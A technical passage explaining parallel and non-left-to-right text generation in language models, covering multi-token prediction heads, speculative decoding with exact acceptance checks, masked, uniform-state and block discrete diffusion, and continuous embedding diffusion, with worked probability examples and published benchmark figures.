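Using the extra heads to write text raises a different problem. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely to come next, and treat each word as one token. The first head correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and the second correctly gives "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each. If a program draws from the two heads independently, it gets:

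| Result | Probability when drawn independently | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Los Angeles | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| New Angeles | 0.25 | 0 |
| Los York | 0.25 | 0 |

Half of the results are nonsense, even though both heads are perfectly accurate. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) states formally that even a model of infinite capacity would have this problem, because each head averages over everything the other positions might contain.

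Translation researchers met this problem years earlier. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) points out that "Thank you" can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank", and that a model that allows both but chooses each word separately must also allow "Danke Dank". It compares such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without consulting the others.

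Taking the most probable token at each position can still produce words that don't belong together. Suppose the next two words are "Harry Potter" with probability 0.4, "Star Wars" with 0.3 and "Clone Wars" with 0.3. The most probable first word is "Harry" and the most probable second word is "Wars", which gives "Harry Wars". *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same pair to show that diffusion models have the same problem when they fill several positions at once.

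The simplest remedy is to draw the tokens in sequence, so that the second can depend on the first. DeepSeek's modules do this. It requires one step per token, but each step takes far less computation than a pass through the whole model.

Another remedy is to model the positions jointly. A table with a probability for every combination would be too large, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion possible pairs. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) has the model draw a hidden variable first. In the example, the variable would select one of the two cities, and the model could then draw both words at once without mixing the cities. *Parallel Token Prediction* gives the network the random numbers that will decide each draw. If a number below 0.5 means "New" at the first position, the network can use that number to predict "York" at the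 second.

The remaining option is to let the draws clash and check them afterwards.

### Speculative decoding

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, devised a check that keeps the full model's probabilities exactly. A cheap drafter proposes tokens and the full model examines them together. Each round has four steps:

1. The drafter writes k tokens and records the probability q that it gave to each possible token at each position.
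2. The full model reads the draft in one forward pass, which gives its own probabilities p at all k positions and at the one after them. It can do this in parallel because, as in training, all the tokens are already there.
3. Working from left to right, the program accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
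4. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the full model's probabilities at the final position.

Suppose the text so far ends in "New", and the two models give these probabilities:

| Next token | Drafter, q | Full model, p | Drafted and accepted, min(p, q) | Shortfall, max(0, p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Orleans | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Jersey | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

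The drafter proposes "York" too often, so the program keeps it only five times in six. The program rejects the draft with a total probability of 0.2 and always replaces it with "Jersey", the only token the drafter proposes too rarely. "Jersey" therefore appears with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, matching the full model's probability.

The same sum works for any token. The rejection probability, R, always equals the total shortfall, so it cancels:

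P(x) = min(p(x), q(x)) + R × max(0, p(x) − q(x)) ÷ R = p(x)

Each token appears with the probability the full model gives it after the preceding text, so by the chain rule the whole text also has its full-model probability. This holds however bad the drafter is. Suppose independent heads draft "New Angeles", and the full model gives "Angeles" a probability of zero after "New". The program then replaces "Angeles" with "York", which slows generation but doesn't make the text worse.

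The drafter's quality decides the speed. Let a be the average chance of accepting a drafted token, and assume that it is the same at every position and that acceptances are independent. Each check yields one token for certain, a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on:

expected tokens per check = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is (1 − 0.328) ÷ 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. Even an endless draft would yield only 5. If drafting one token takes 5% as long as a full pass, the round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step, so generation speeds up by a factor of about 2.8. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarisation model. They also calculated that drafting from a simple table of which token tends to follow which, with an acceptance rate of about 0.2,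 would make that model 1.25 times as fast on translation.

The extra speed comes from using processor time that would otherwise be idle. In the example, the full model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, so it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token, but it reads its weights only once per round. A busy server has less idle time, but Gloeckle and colleagues still measured a threefold speed-up on code with 42 texts in a batch. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's module raises generation speed by 1.8 times, with 80% to 90% of its drafted tokens accepted, but slightly reduces throughput. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that at 80% acceptance, a provider could raise the throughput of Llama 3 70B by 66% and double the throughput of the 405-billion-parameter version, at the same cost per token.

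The speed-up also varies with the text. Gloeckle and colleagues' model ran 3.05 times as fast on code and 2.67 times as fast on books. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) likewise reports consistent disparities in speed-up. Users whose text the drafter predicts poorly get output of the same quality but wait longer for it.

### Extra heads in 2025 and 2026 models

DeepSeek's sequential design has spread widely. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that use it, and Teoh names DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3 as more recent users of multi-token prediction. These developers can keep the modules after training and use them as drafters.

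Some design choices are now made only for speed. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with one prediction module but uses it to draft two tokens, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports that this mismatch lowers the acceptance rate for the second token. GLM-5's developers therefore trained three modules that share parameters, so together they need no more parameter memory than one. With four drafting steps, their model accepted an average of 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

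Developers can also add heads to a finished model. *AdaMTP* (2026) calls this common practice, because it requires only a fraction of the original training. The added heads are useful mainly for speed. When Gloeckle and colleagues continued training Llama 2 with four-token prediction, its coding ability did not improve significantly. They also found that heads trained from the start were much more accurate.

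Google uses the name "multi-token prediction" for the drafters of its open Gemma 4 models, but their purpose is to speed up generation. *Accelerating Gemma 4* (Lacombe and Grootendorst, 2026) reports speed-ups of up to three times. Each drafter is a small model that reuses the main model's last-layer hidden states and KV cache, so it doesn't reprocess the earlier text. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Multi-Token Prediction (MTP) using Hugging Face Transformers*, the drafters are autoregressive, so they avoid the "New Angeles" problem by drawing tokens in sequence.

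Multi-token prediction can fail to speed up the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model. Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* explains that each drafted token may need different experts, so checking the tokens requires reading more weights from memory. With a single user, this can cancel the gain on some hardware. With four to eight requests at once, the requests share more of the experts, and Lacombe and Grootendorst report a speed-up of about 2.2 times on Apple chips.

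All of these systems write tokens in the same order as next-token prediction, and none lets a model revise earlier tokens. Any chain of thought still appears in full as text, so an overseer can read as much as before. Training with extra heads changes the model's parameters and therefore its answers, but drafting with an exact check does not change the distribution of its output.

*Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) asks whether a model could instead learn to draw several tokens directly, with no rejection step. That would save the computation needed to check the tokens, but no later step would correct tokens that don't fit together, so the model would have to learn their joint probabilities accurately.

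## Discrete diffusion: filling in or correcting a damaged draft

Multi-token prediction still generates text from left to right, but discrete diffusion does not generate text in that order. In training, a program damages texts and the network learns to repair them. To write, the network starts from a fully damaged draft and repairs it over several passes. "Discrete" means that the damage hides or swaps tokens instead of adding noise to the vectors that represent them. Most of these models use masked diffusion, which hides tokens behind a mask symbol.

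### Hiding tokens and scoring the guesses

For each training text, the program draws a random number t between 0 and 1, then replaces each token independently with the mask symbol with probability t. The text is intact at t = 0 and fully masked at t = 1. At t = 0.25, an eight-token sentence has two tokens masked on average. Researchers call this the forward process, and generation runs it in reverse.

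The network reads the damaged text and gives probabilities for the token at each masked position. It is usually an ordinary transformer, except that every position can attend to every other, so a guess can draw on the words after a gap as well as those before it. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA with this loss:

loss = average over t and random masks of [ (1/t) × sum over masked positions of −log p(true token | damaged text) ]

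The sum includes only hidden tokens, so the factor 1/t corrects for the fraction the program hid. At t = 0.25, the sum for an eight-token sentence has about two terms, and multiplying by 4 scales it to the size of an eight-term sum. Each draw therefore estimates the loss for the whole text.

### Why the loss bounds the likelihood

The chain rule works in any order, as the "Dogs chase cats" example showed. A network that can fill any gap from any set of visible tokens can therefore write a text one token at a time in a random order. Ou, Nie and colleagues proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) that the masked diffusion loss equals the average loss of such a model over all orders.

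To see why, suppose a random order has reached the point where k tokens are still hidden. Each is equally likely to appear next, so the expected loss at that step is the average of their k losses. The total over all steps, from everything hidden to one token hidden, therefore gives each hidden token a weight of 1/k at the step where k are hidden. The factor 1/t produces the same weights once the program averages over t.

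The training loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which next-token training measures exactly. A model that picks its order at random gives a text the average of its probabilities under the different orders. Suppose a two-token text has probability 0.2 when written forwards and 0.05 when written backwards. The average is 0.125, which gives a true loss of 2.08. The training loss averages the losses for the two orders, 1.61 and 3.00, which gives 2.30. The average of the losses is never lower than the loss of the average probability, so the training loss can only overstate the true loss. A perfect model would give the text the same probability in both orders, and the training loss would then equal the true loss.

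Published perplexities for diffusion models are therefore upper bounds too. They also apply to a model that reveals one token at a time. If a program fills several positions in one pass, it draws them independently, and the bound doesn't account for clashes like "New Angeles".

BERT, Google's 2018 model for analysing text, had already been trained to fill gaps, but with a fixed share of tokens hidden. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the diffusion loss is a weighted average of BERT-style losses at all masking rates. The high rates matter because generation begins with every token hidden, which BERT was not trained to handle. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes XLNet as learning to predict tokens in random orders, but still one at a time. A masked diffusion network predicts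 every hidden position in each pass, so the program can keep any number of those predictions.

### Eight tokens in four passes

Suppose a user asks "Where did the cat sleep?" and the model has to answer in eight tokens and four passes. The question stays visible and the answer starts as eight masks. In each pass, the network predicts every masked position, and the program keeps the two most confident predictions and masks the rest again. The table gives the top prediction at each position with an invented probability. The predictions the program keeps are in bold.

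| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **The 0.93** | **cat 0.96** | slept 0.81 | on 0.50 | the 0.78 | kitchen 0.26 | all 0.44 | night 0.47 |
| 2 | The | cat | **slept 0.88** | on 0.51 | **the 0.82** | kitchen 0.26 | all 0.45 | night 0.48 |
| 3 | The | cat | slept | **on 0.52** | the | kitchen 0.27 | all 0.47 | **night 0.49** |
| 4 | The | cat | slept | on | the | **sofa 0.45** | **all 0.97** | night |

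Keeping all eight predictions from the first pass would have given "The cat slept on the kitchen all night". "Kitchen" was the top prediction at position 6 because of answers that say "in the kitchen", while "on" was narrowly the top prediction at position 4 because of other answers. Once "on" is in place, "kitchen" is no longer the network's top prediction.

LLaDA follows the same procedure. When the damage falls from level t to level s, the program masks a fraction s/t of the new predictions again. In the second pass above, the level falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the program masks two thirds of the six predictions again. The number of passes is adjustable, and using fewer makes generation faster but usually makes the text worse.

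For plain masked diffusion, there is a limit to what more passes can do. If the program decides at random when to reveal each token, many steps reveal nothing, and it can skip the network on those steps because the input hasn't changed. Ou and colleagues calculate the expected number of forward passes for n steps and L tokens as

n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᴸ)

Generating 1,024 tokens takes about 647 passes with 1,024 steps and about 906 with 4,096 steps. It never takes more than 1,024 passes, one per token.

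### Which positions to fill first

In theory the program should choose the positions at random, since the forward process hid them at random. In practice, Nie and colleagues keep the most confident predictions, a rule they borrowed from the image generator MaskGIT. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) lists random, confidence-based and entropy-based orders as in use. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities at a position are, so it depends on the runners-up as well as the top prediction. LLaDA can also divide its answer into blocks and finish each one before starting the next, which restores much of the left-to-right order.

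A confidence rule can find an easier order than left to right. On the path-star graph, a diffusion model that placed the goal first could write the path backwards, which turns every step into a look-up. But the rule can also commit the model to an uncertain choice. In the table above, the model chose "on" over "in" with a confidence of only 0.52, and the rest of the answer had to fit that choice.

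### Remasking: reopening a position

Plain masked diffusion cannot undo such a choice. The forward process either leaves a token unchanged or masks it, so the reverse process treats any visible token as correct and keeps it with probability 1. Sahoo and colleagues built this rule into their network, which copies visible tokens to its output.

Training doesn't teach the network to detect errors either. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the loss ignores the network's outputs at visible positions. Visible tokens are also always correct in training, much as earlier tokens are under teacher forcing, but some are wrong during generation.

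Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, give the example of a sentence that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". Filling both positions at once can produce "She sell", and the mistake then stays. Their remedy, ReMDM, masks each visible token again with a small probability σ at every step, so that the network can fill it afresh with more of the text in view. (LLaDA's authors also use the word "remasking", but for discarding new predictions. LLaDA's own procedure never reopens a token it has kept.)

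To stay on schedule, the program has to fill other positions faster. Suppose 50 of 100 tokens are visible and the schedule requires 60 after the next step. Plain masked diffusion reveals 10. If σ is 0.1, the program hides 5 of the visible tokens and reveals 15 of the other 50. The expected share of visible tokens at each step is the same as in plain masked diffusion, so the method works on a trained masked diffusion model without retraining. The program can also use a larger σ for tokens it placed with low confidence. In another version, it writes most of the draft normally, then spends many steps hiding and refilling small parts of it.

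Wang and colleagues tested this on a small model that generated web text 1,024 tokens long. They scored it with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones, with 1 as the best score. They avoided the more common measure, the perplexity another model assigns to the samples, because repetitive text can score well on it. For example, a text consisting of "love love love" scored an excellent 1.5.

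| Sampling steps | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masked diffusion | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| With remasking | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.610 | 0.656 |

Extra steps helped remasking a lot but hardly helped the plain method. However, a next-token model with the same architecture scored 0.760 in 1,024 steps, and remasking needed four times as many to come close. Remasking improved LLaDA only slightly. Its accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from 45.2% to 46.1%. Those answers were at most 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for errors to build up.

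Later work treats the extra steps as a way to reason as well as to fix mistakes. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) calls them a second way to use computation on an answer, separate from a chain of thought. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) found that hiding and refilling random tokens improved results on logic and coding tasks. The size of the improvement depended on how tightly the answer's tokens constrain one another.

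### Uniform-state diffusion: random tokens in place of masks

Uniform-state diffusion makes revision part of training. The forward process replaces tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary instead of hiding them. At t = 1, every token is random. The input doesn't mark which tokens are original, so the network has to assess every position, and at each step it can keep a token or change it to any other. *Know When to Hold 'em* (2026) identifies this as the source of the method's ability to correct itself.

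Bayes' rule shows how the judgement works. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and let p be the probability of a token given the rest of the draft. The chance that the forward process left that token in place is

(1 − t) × p ÷ [ (1 − t) × p + t ÷ 32,000 ]

At t = 0.5, "sofa" with p = 0.45 is almost certainly original. "Kitchen" after "slept on the", with p = 0.00001, has only a 24% chance of being original, so the sampler will probably replace it. At t = 0.05, the same "kitchen" has an 86% chance, because few tokens should still be random by then. An odd word that remains until the last passes is therefore likely to stay.

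Google uses this kind of diffusion in DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model. If the model's confidence in a token drops during a pass, the sampler can replace the token with a random one, and the network then predicts that token again.

Masking is nevertheless easier to learn, since the mask symbols show where the damage is. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared masked and uniform-state diffusion in pre-training and found masked diffusion better on every measure by a wide margin. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also lists worse perplexity as the drawback of uniform-state diffusion, but reports that it produces better text with few sampling steps.

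The difference may depend on scale. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that uniform-state diffusion trailed masked diffusion at small sizes, but the gap shrank as models grew. Uniform-state diffusion scaled best when data was the limit rather than computation. The paper suggests that its harder task needs a larger network. Designers can also mix the two kinds of damage, so that a model learns both to fill gaps and to check visible tokens for errors.

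### Fixed length and the lost cache

A diffusion model that repairs a whole answer at once needs a maximum length set before it starts. LLaDA starts with a fixed number of masks, fills any it doesn't need with end-of-text tokens, and removes those afterwards. If it starts with 1,024 masks and the answer takes 50 tokens, every pass still processes 1,024 positions. An answer that needs more than 1,024 tokens will not fit.

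The other obstacle is the loss of the KV cache. Every position in LLaDA attends to every other, so each pass has to recompute all the keys and values. A next-token model with a cache processes each position of a 1,024-token answer about once, while a diffusion model that writes the same answer in 256 passes processes each position 256 times.

Block diffusion answers both problems. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, apply the chain rule to blocks of tokens and use diffusion only inside each block:

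P(text) = P(block 1) × P(block 2 | block 1) × P(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) × …

Generation then goes as follows:

1. The program adds a block of masks after the text so far.
2. The network fills the block over several passes. Positions in the block attend to one another and to the stored keys and values of all earlier blocks.
3. When the block is complete, the network runs over it once more to compute its final keys and values, and the program adds these to the cache.
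4. The program starts another block, unless the text has ended.

The text can now be any length, and the model doesn't need to recompute finished blocks. The method is the same as next-token prediction when each block is one token, and the same as ordinary diffusion when a single block covers the whole text.

Training is harder because the network must repair each block while looking at undamaged versions of the blocks before it. Every token therefore goes through the network twice, once damaged and once clean. Arriola and colleagues join the two copies into one long input and control which positions can attend to each other. This is 20% to 25% faster than two separate passes, but it can still take up to twice as long as ordinary diffusion training. To limit the extra training time, they used ordinary diffusion for the first 850,000 steps and trained with blocks for only the last 150,000.

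The table compares 110-million-parameter models trained on web text. Lower numbers are better in both columns. The right-hand column gives GPT-2 Large's scores for 1,024-token samples.

| Model | Perplexity on held-out text | Perplexity of its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 17.54 | 14.1 |
| Block diffusion, 4 tokens | at most 20.73 | 25.7 |
| Block diffusion, 8 tokens | at most 21.68 | 30.4 |
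| Block diffusion, 16 tokens | at most 22.27 | 33.4 |
| Masked diffusion, whole text | at most 22.98 | 46.8 |

Smaller blocks bring quality closer to next-token prediction but leave fewer positions to fill in parallel. The samples in the table took about 1,000 passes each, or roughly one per token, so they don't show how quality changes when block diffusion runs faster. Block diffusion can also generate much longer text than SEDD, an earlier diffusion model that could not go past its training length of 1,024 tokens. The longest of 500 samples from the model with 16-token blocks ran to 9,982 tokens.

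Arriola and colleagues also traced part of diffusion's disadvantage to noisy training. With blocks of one token, the diffusion loss equals the next-token loss on average, so the two should give the same result. On news sentences, however, perplexity was 25.56 with diffusion and 22.88 with next-token training. Diffusion masks only half the tokens on average and learns only from those. Masking every token every time eliminated the difference.

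That fix doesn't work for larger blocks, because the network also has to learn from partly filled-in drafts. But very light masking makes the task too easy, and very heavy masking leaves little to learn beyond how common each word is. Keeping the masking rate between 45% and 95% lowered perplexity for four-token blocks from 30.18 to 29.21. For 16-token blocks, a range of 30% to 80% worked better.

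Generating text in blocks has its own drawbacks. *Set Diffusion* (2026) notes that each block has to wait for the one before it, which limits parallel writing and rules out edits at arbitrary places. A block is also final once it is in the cache, even if the method used within it allows revision. DiffusionGemma, which uses 256-token blocks, can correct a token only until its block is complete. *One Block Ahead* (2026) describes DiffusionGemma as the only model its authors know of that combines blocks with uniform-state diffusion.

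### From D3PM to iLLaDA

D3PM, a 2021 framework by Austin and colleagues, represents damage as a table of the probabilities that each token turns into each other token at a given step. These probabilities can be set to mask tokens or to replace them at random. According to *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), Austin and colleagues also tried replacing tokens with similar ones, but this was harder to tune and less stable than masking.

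SEDD, introduced in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023), instead learns the ratio of a text's probability after one token changes to its probability before. Ou and colleagues later showed that for masked tokens, this ratio is the new token's probability given the visible tokens, multiplied by a factor that depends only on t, so the network doesn't need t as an input.

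Sahoo and colleagues simplified the diffusion training objective to the weighted BERT-style loss in their model, MDLM. They also found that much of the improvement over D3PM came from ordinary engineering, such as a larger vocabulary and a more modern network.

LLaDA scaled discrete diffusion up to 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens, followed by fine-tuning on instructions. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) started from a trained next-token model instead of random parameters.

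iLLaDA, by Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, keeps LLaDA's loss but trains on 12 trillion tokens and drops the fixed answer length. LLaDA's fine-tuning padded short answers with end-of-text tokens. iLLaDA's runs the examples together with a single end token after each, and masks prompts as well as answers. At generation time, the program can then add one block of masks after another until an end token appears.

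### Training from scratch or converting an existing model

Dream began as Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model from Alibaba. Unlike in a standard masked diffusion model, positions in Qwen can't attend to later ones, and the hidden state at each position predicts the following token rather than the token at that position.

Ye and colleagues let every position attend to every other but kept Qwen's one-place shift, so Dream predicts the token at position 6 from the hidden state at position 5. They also gave masked tokens more weight in the loss when visible tokens were nearby. The team then continued training on 580 billion tokens of text, maths and code.

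The head start helped in a test on a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. The converted model's loss was high at first, because the change in attention disrupted what the model had learned, but it stayed below that of a model trained from scratch throughout training. Training updates that were too large quickly destroyed the original model's knowledge of language, while updates that were too small left it unable to learn diffusion.

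Dream's conversion used a quarter as much text as LLaDA's training, and Ye and colleagues take Dream's better scores as support for their method. But the comparison makes conversion look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the 18 trillion tokens already used to train Qwen2.5, the model Dream started from. Conversion takes little additional training for anyone who has a good next-token model, which is probably why *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it as a growing trend. Its examples include the model that Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

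Training from scratch gives cleaner evidence about diffusion itself, since none of the model's ability comes from next-token training. *LLaDA-MoE* (2025), like LLaDA and iLLaDA, trains from scratch, with a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1.4 billion parameters per token.

### Diffusion as a drafter

A diffusion model can also supplement a next-token model instead of replacing it, by serving as the drafter in speculative decoding. A diffusion drafter can propose a whole block of tokens in one pass, while an autoregressive drafter needs one pass per token.

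The earlier formula gives the speed-up from drafting with diffusion. Suppose each drafting pass takes 5% as long as a pass of the full model, which accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8. A draft of 15 tokens then yields 4.9 tokens per check on average. If the tokens are drafted one at a time, drafting and checking together take 1.75 times as long as an ordinary step, for a speed-up of 2.8. Drafting them all in a single diffusion pass reduces that to 1.05 times as long, for a speed-up of 4.6.

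But the drafter draws the tokens in a single pass independently, so they sometimes clash and the full model will reject more of them. If the acceptance rate falls to 0.7, the speed-up drops to 3.2. More drafting passes would reduce the clashes, but they would take longer and complicate the acceptance rule, which uses the probability the drafter gave to each token. After one pass, those probabilities are the network's outputs, but after several, they depend on the order in which the drafter filled the positions.

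DFlash uses a small block diffusion model as the drafter and gives it hidden states from the full model, so its drafts use what the full model has already computed. TiDAR uses one network both to draft by diffusion and to check drafts from left to right. In a single forward pass, it uses some positions to check the previous draft and others to prepare the next one.

With an exact check, a poor draft again only slows generation. But diffusion's other abilities can be used only within the draft, because the system accepts tokens strictly from left to right and cannot revise them afterward.

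## Continuous diffusion: adding noise to the vectors that represent tokens

Continuous diffusion adds random noise to the vectors that represent tokens, much as image generators add it to pixels, whereas discrete diffusion corrupts whole tokens. Researchers largely dropped continuous diffusion for language after 2023 and returned to it in 2026, mainly because it might let a model write many tokens in very few passes.

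### From tokens to noise and back

A vocabulary has nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a program can't make a token slightly noisy. It first has to replace each token with an embedding, a vector that stands for that token. It then mixes in Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the simplest version,

noisy vector = (1 − t) × embedding + t × noise

As before, the text is intact at t = 0 and completely damaged at t = 1. The network reads the noisy vectors at all positions and learns to predict the clean ones.

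To write, the program starts with pure noise at every position and lowers t in steps. At each step it moves the vectors part of the way towards the network's prediction. Going from level t to a lower level s gives

new vector = (s/t) × current vector + (1 − s/t) × predicted clean vector

Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) for "dog". At t = 0.5, one position holds the vector (0.2, 0.9), and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. The predicted clean vector is the mean of the two embeddings weighted by these probabilities, (0.94, 0.18). The step to s = 0.4 changes the position's vector to about (0.35, 0.76). At the last step, the program picks the most probable token.

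At the same point, masked diffusion would have to commit to "cat" or leave the position masked. The continuous vector can carry information about both candidates into the next pass. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (Bai, Izermine and colleagues, 2026) found that continuous models solved mazes and Sudoku puzzles more accurately than discrete models of the same size when both ran for few steps. On one set of mazes, a continuous model reached 95% accuracy in 64 steps with 36.5% fewer parameters than MDLM, the masked diffusion model of Sahoo and colleagues.

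### Embeddings that collapse or grow

Much of the evidence on how to design these models comes from three built in 2026. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) introduced RePlaid, an updated version of the 2023 model Plaid. *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang et al., 2026) trained a 130-million-parameter model of the same name. *Large Flow Language Models* (Chavan, Lee et al., 2026) converted Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters into a block-by-block continuous model called Lafa.

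The table shows how RePlaid and a small version of Lafa did when their developers removed one component at a time.

| Version | RePlaid: perplexity on web text (lower is better) | Lafa: average accuracy on three tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 22.1 | 38.0 |
| Embeddings not trained | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Noise schedule not learned | 24.4 | – |
| No self-conditioning | 23.6 | 32.3 |

Learning the embeddings made the biggest difference to RePlaid, but learned embeddings can collapse. If training only minimises the distance between predicted and true vectors, it can reduce that distance to zero by giving every token the same embedding. The vectors then no longer show which token they represent. A loss term that requires the network to identify the original tokens prevents this.

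Embeddings can also grow longer during training. Noise of a fixed size hardly affects very long vectors, so longer embeddings make the task easier without making the model better. Plaid therefore fixes the length of every embedding at 1. Lafa keeps each embedding at the length it had in Qwen and learns only its direction, which raised accuracy from 36.9% to 38.0%.

Fixed vectors avoid both problems. The simplest are one-hot vectors, which are as long as the vocabulary and have a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Deschenaux and Gulcehre argue in *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* that such long vectors make training take too much compute. All one-hot vectors are also equally far apart, so noise is no more likely to turn "cat" into "dog" than into "umbrella". RePlaid's embeddings have only 16 numbers each, and Yang and colleagues calculate that the embedding operations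 therefore need about one-fiftieth of the compute they would need with one-hot vectors.

*ELF* (2026) describes a model that mainly uses frozen embeddings from T5, an older Google language model. These embeddings depend on the surrounding text, so the same word can have different vectors in different sentences. ELF is small. The version tested in *Self-Regularized Flow Language Models* (2026) has 105 million parameters and takes 64 steps to generate a text.

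### Squared error or cross-entropy

The network can learn to remove noise with either of two losses. Squared error measures the distance between the predicted vector and the true one. Cross-entropy, the loss used in next-token training, requires the network to predict a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted vector is then the mean of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, as in the "cat" and "dog" example. This averaging requires each token to have a single embedding. ELF's vectors vary with context, so ELF learns to remove noise with squared error and uses cross-entropy only to learn to turn the finished vectors into tokens.

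The evidence on which loss is better is mixed. In an early version of the small Lafa model, squared error alone gave 29.7% accuracy, cross-entropy alone 33.6%, and the two together 35.8%. RePlaid uses a weighted squared error that, with two smaller terms, gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. But adding cross-entropy to this loss raised perplexity from 22.1 to 26.1, and Yang and colleagues found that it pushed the embeddings apart and disrupted their learned structure. The two results don't directly conflict, because Lafa started from Qwen's embeddings and its experiment measured accuracy rather than perplexity.

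### Why most noise levels teach nothing

Chen and colleagues first trained LangFlow on noise levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. The loss was close to zero until noise made up about 80% of the mixture. Below that level, the network could already identify the tokens, so it had almost nothing to learn.

One-hot vectors show why recovering the token changes so abruptly from easy to impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the largest noise value is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. At t = 0.1, the true token's entry is about 0.9 and the largest wrong entry is about 0.42, so the right token is obvious. At t = 0.3, the true token's entry is about 0.7 and the largest wrong entry is about 1.26, so picking the largest entry gives the wrong token more than nine times in ten. Nearly all the change happens between those two noise levels. LangFlow's learned embeddings move this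 range towards higher noise levels, but it is still narrow.

An image generator's schedule therefore wastes most of its steps when used for text. CDCD, a continuous model from 2022, introduced a remedy that several later models have adapted. During training, it measures the network's uncertainty at each noise level, then spaces the levels so that every step resolves about the same amount of uncertainty. A similar schedule reduced LangFlow's generative perplexity (the perplexity of its samples under another model) from about 1,000 to 154.

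### Self-conditioning

In ordinary diffusion, the network makes each prediction from the current noisy vectors alone. Self-conditioning also gives it the prediction from the previous step, which it can refine. There is no previous step in training, so for a random share of the examples (a quarter in LangFlow) the network runs twice, and the second run receives the first prediction as input. Generation needs no extra pass because the previous prediction is already available.

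The table shows a clear gain for both models. *Designing Transformers for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested several changes to LangFlow, and weighting the fed-back prediction by its confidence during training improved generative perplexity the most.

With many steps, the method reduces variety because each confident prediction makes the next one more confident. RePlaid's scores on MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text, improved up to 256 steps but got worse at 512 and 1,024.

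### From Plaid's 64-fold gap to RePlaid's 20-fold gap

Diffusion-LM, published in 2022, added noise to word embeddings and emphasised control over the output. CDCD followed later that year with a design meant to be familiar to people who trained ordinary language models. Both could use methods developed for images.

In May 2023, Plaid's developers estimated that it needed 64 times as much training compute as a next-token model to reach the same likelihood. Nearly all new work on diffusion language models after that used discrete methods. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Sander Dieleman, who worked on CDCD, suggests two reasons for the shift, which he calls speculative. The field judged methods mainly by training efficiency, so the 64-fold gap mattered. After ChatGPT, researchers also wanted to match strong next-token models, and discrete diffusion looked closer to them.

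Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same data, architecture and compute budgets for every method. To match a next-token model's loss, RePlaid needed about 20 times as much compute, MDLM needed 14 times as much, and Duo, a uniform-state model, needed 22 times as much. Part of the drop from Plaid's 64 to RePlaid's 20 comes from the change in test conditions.

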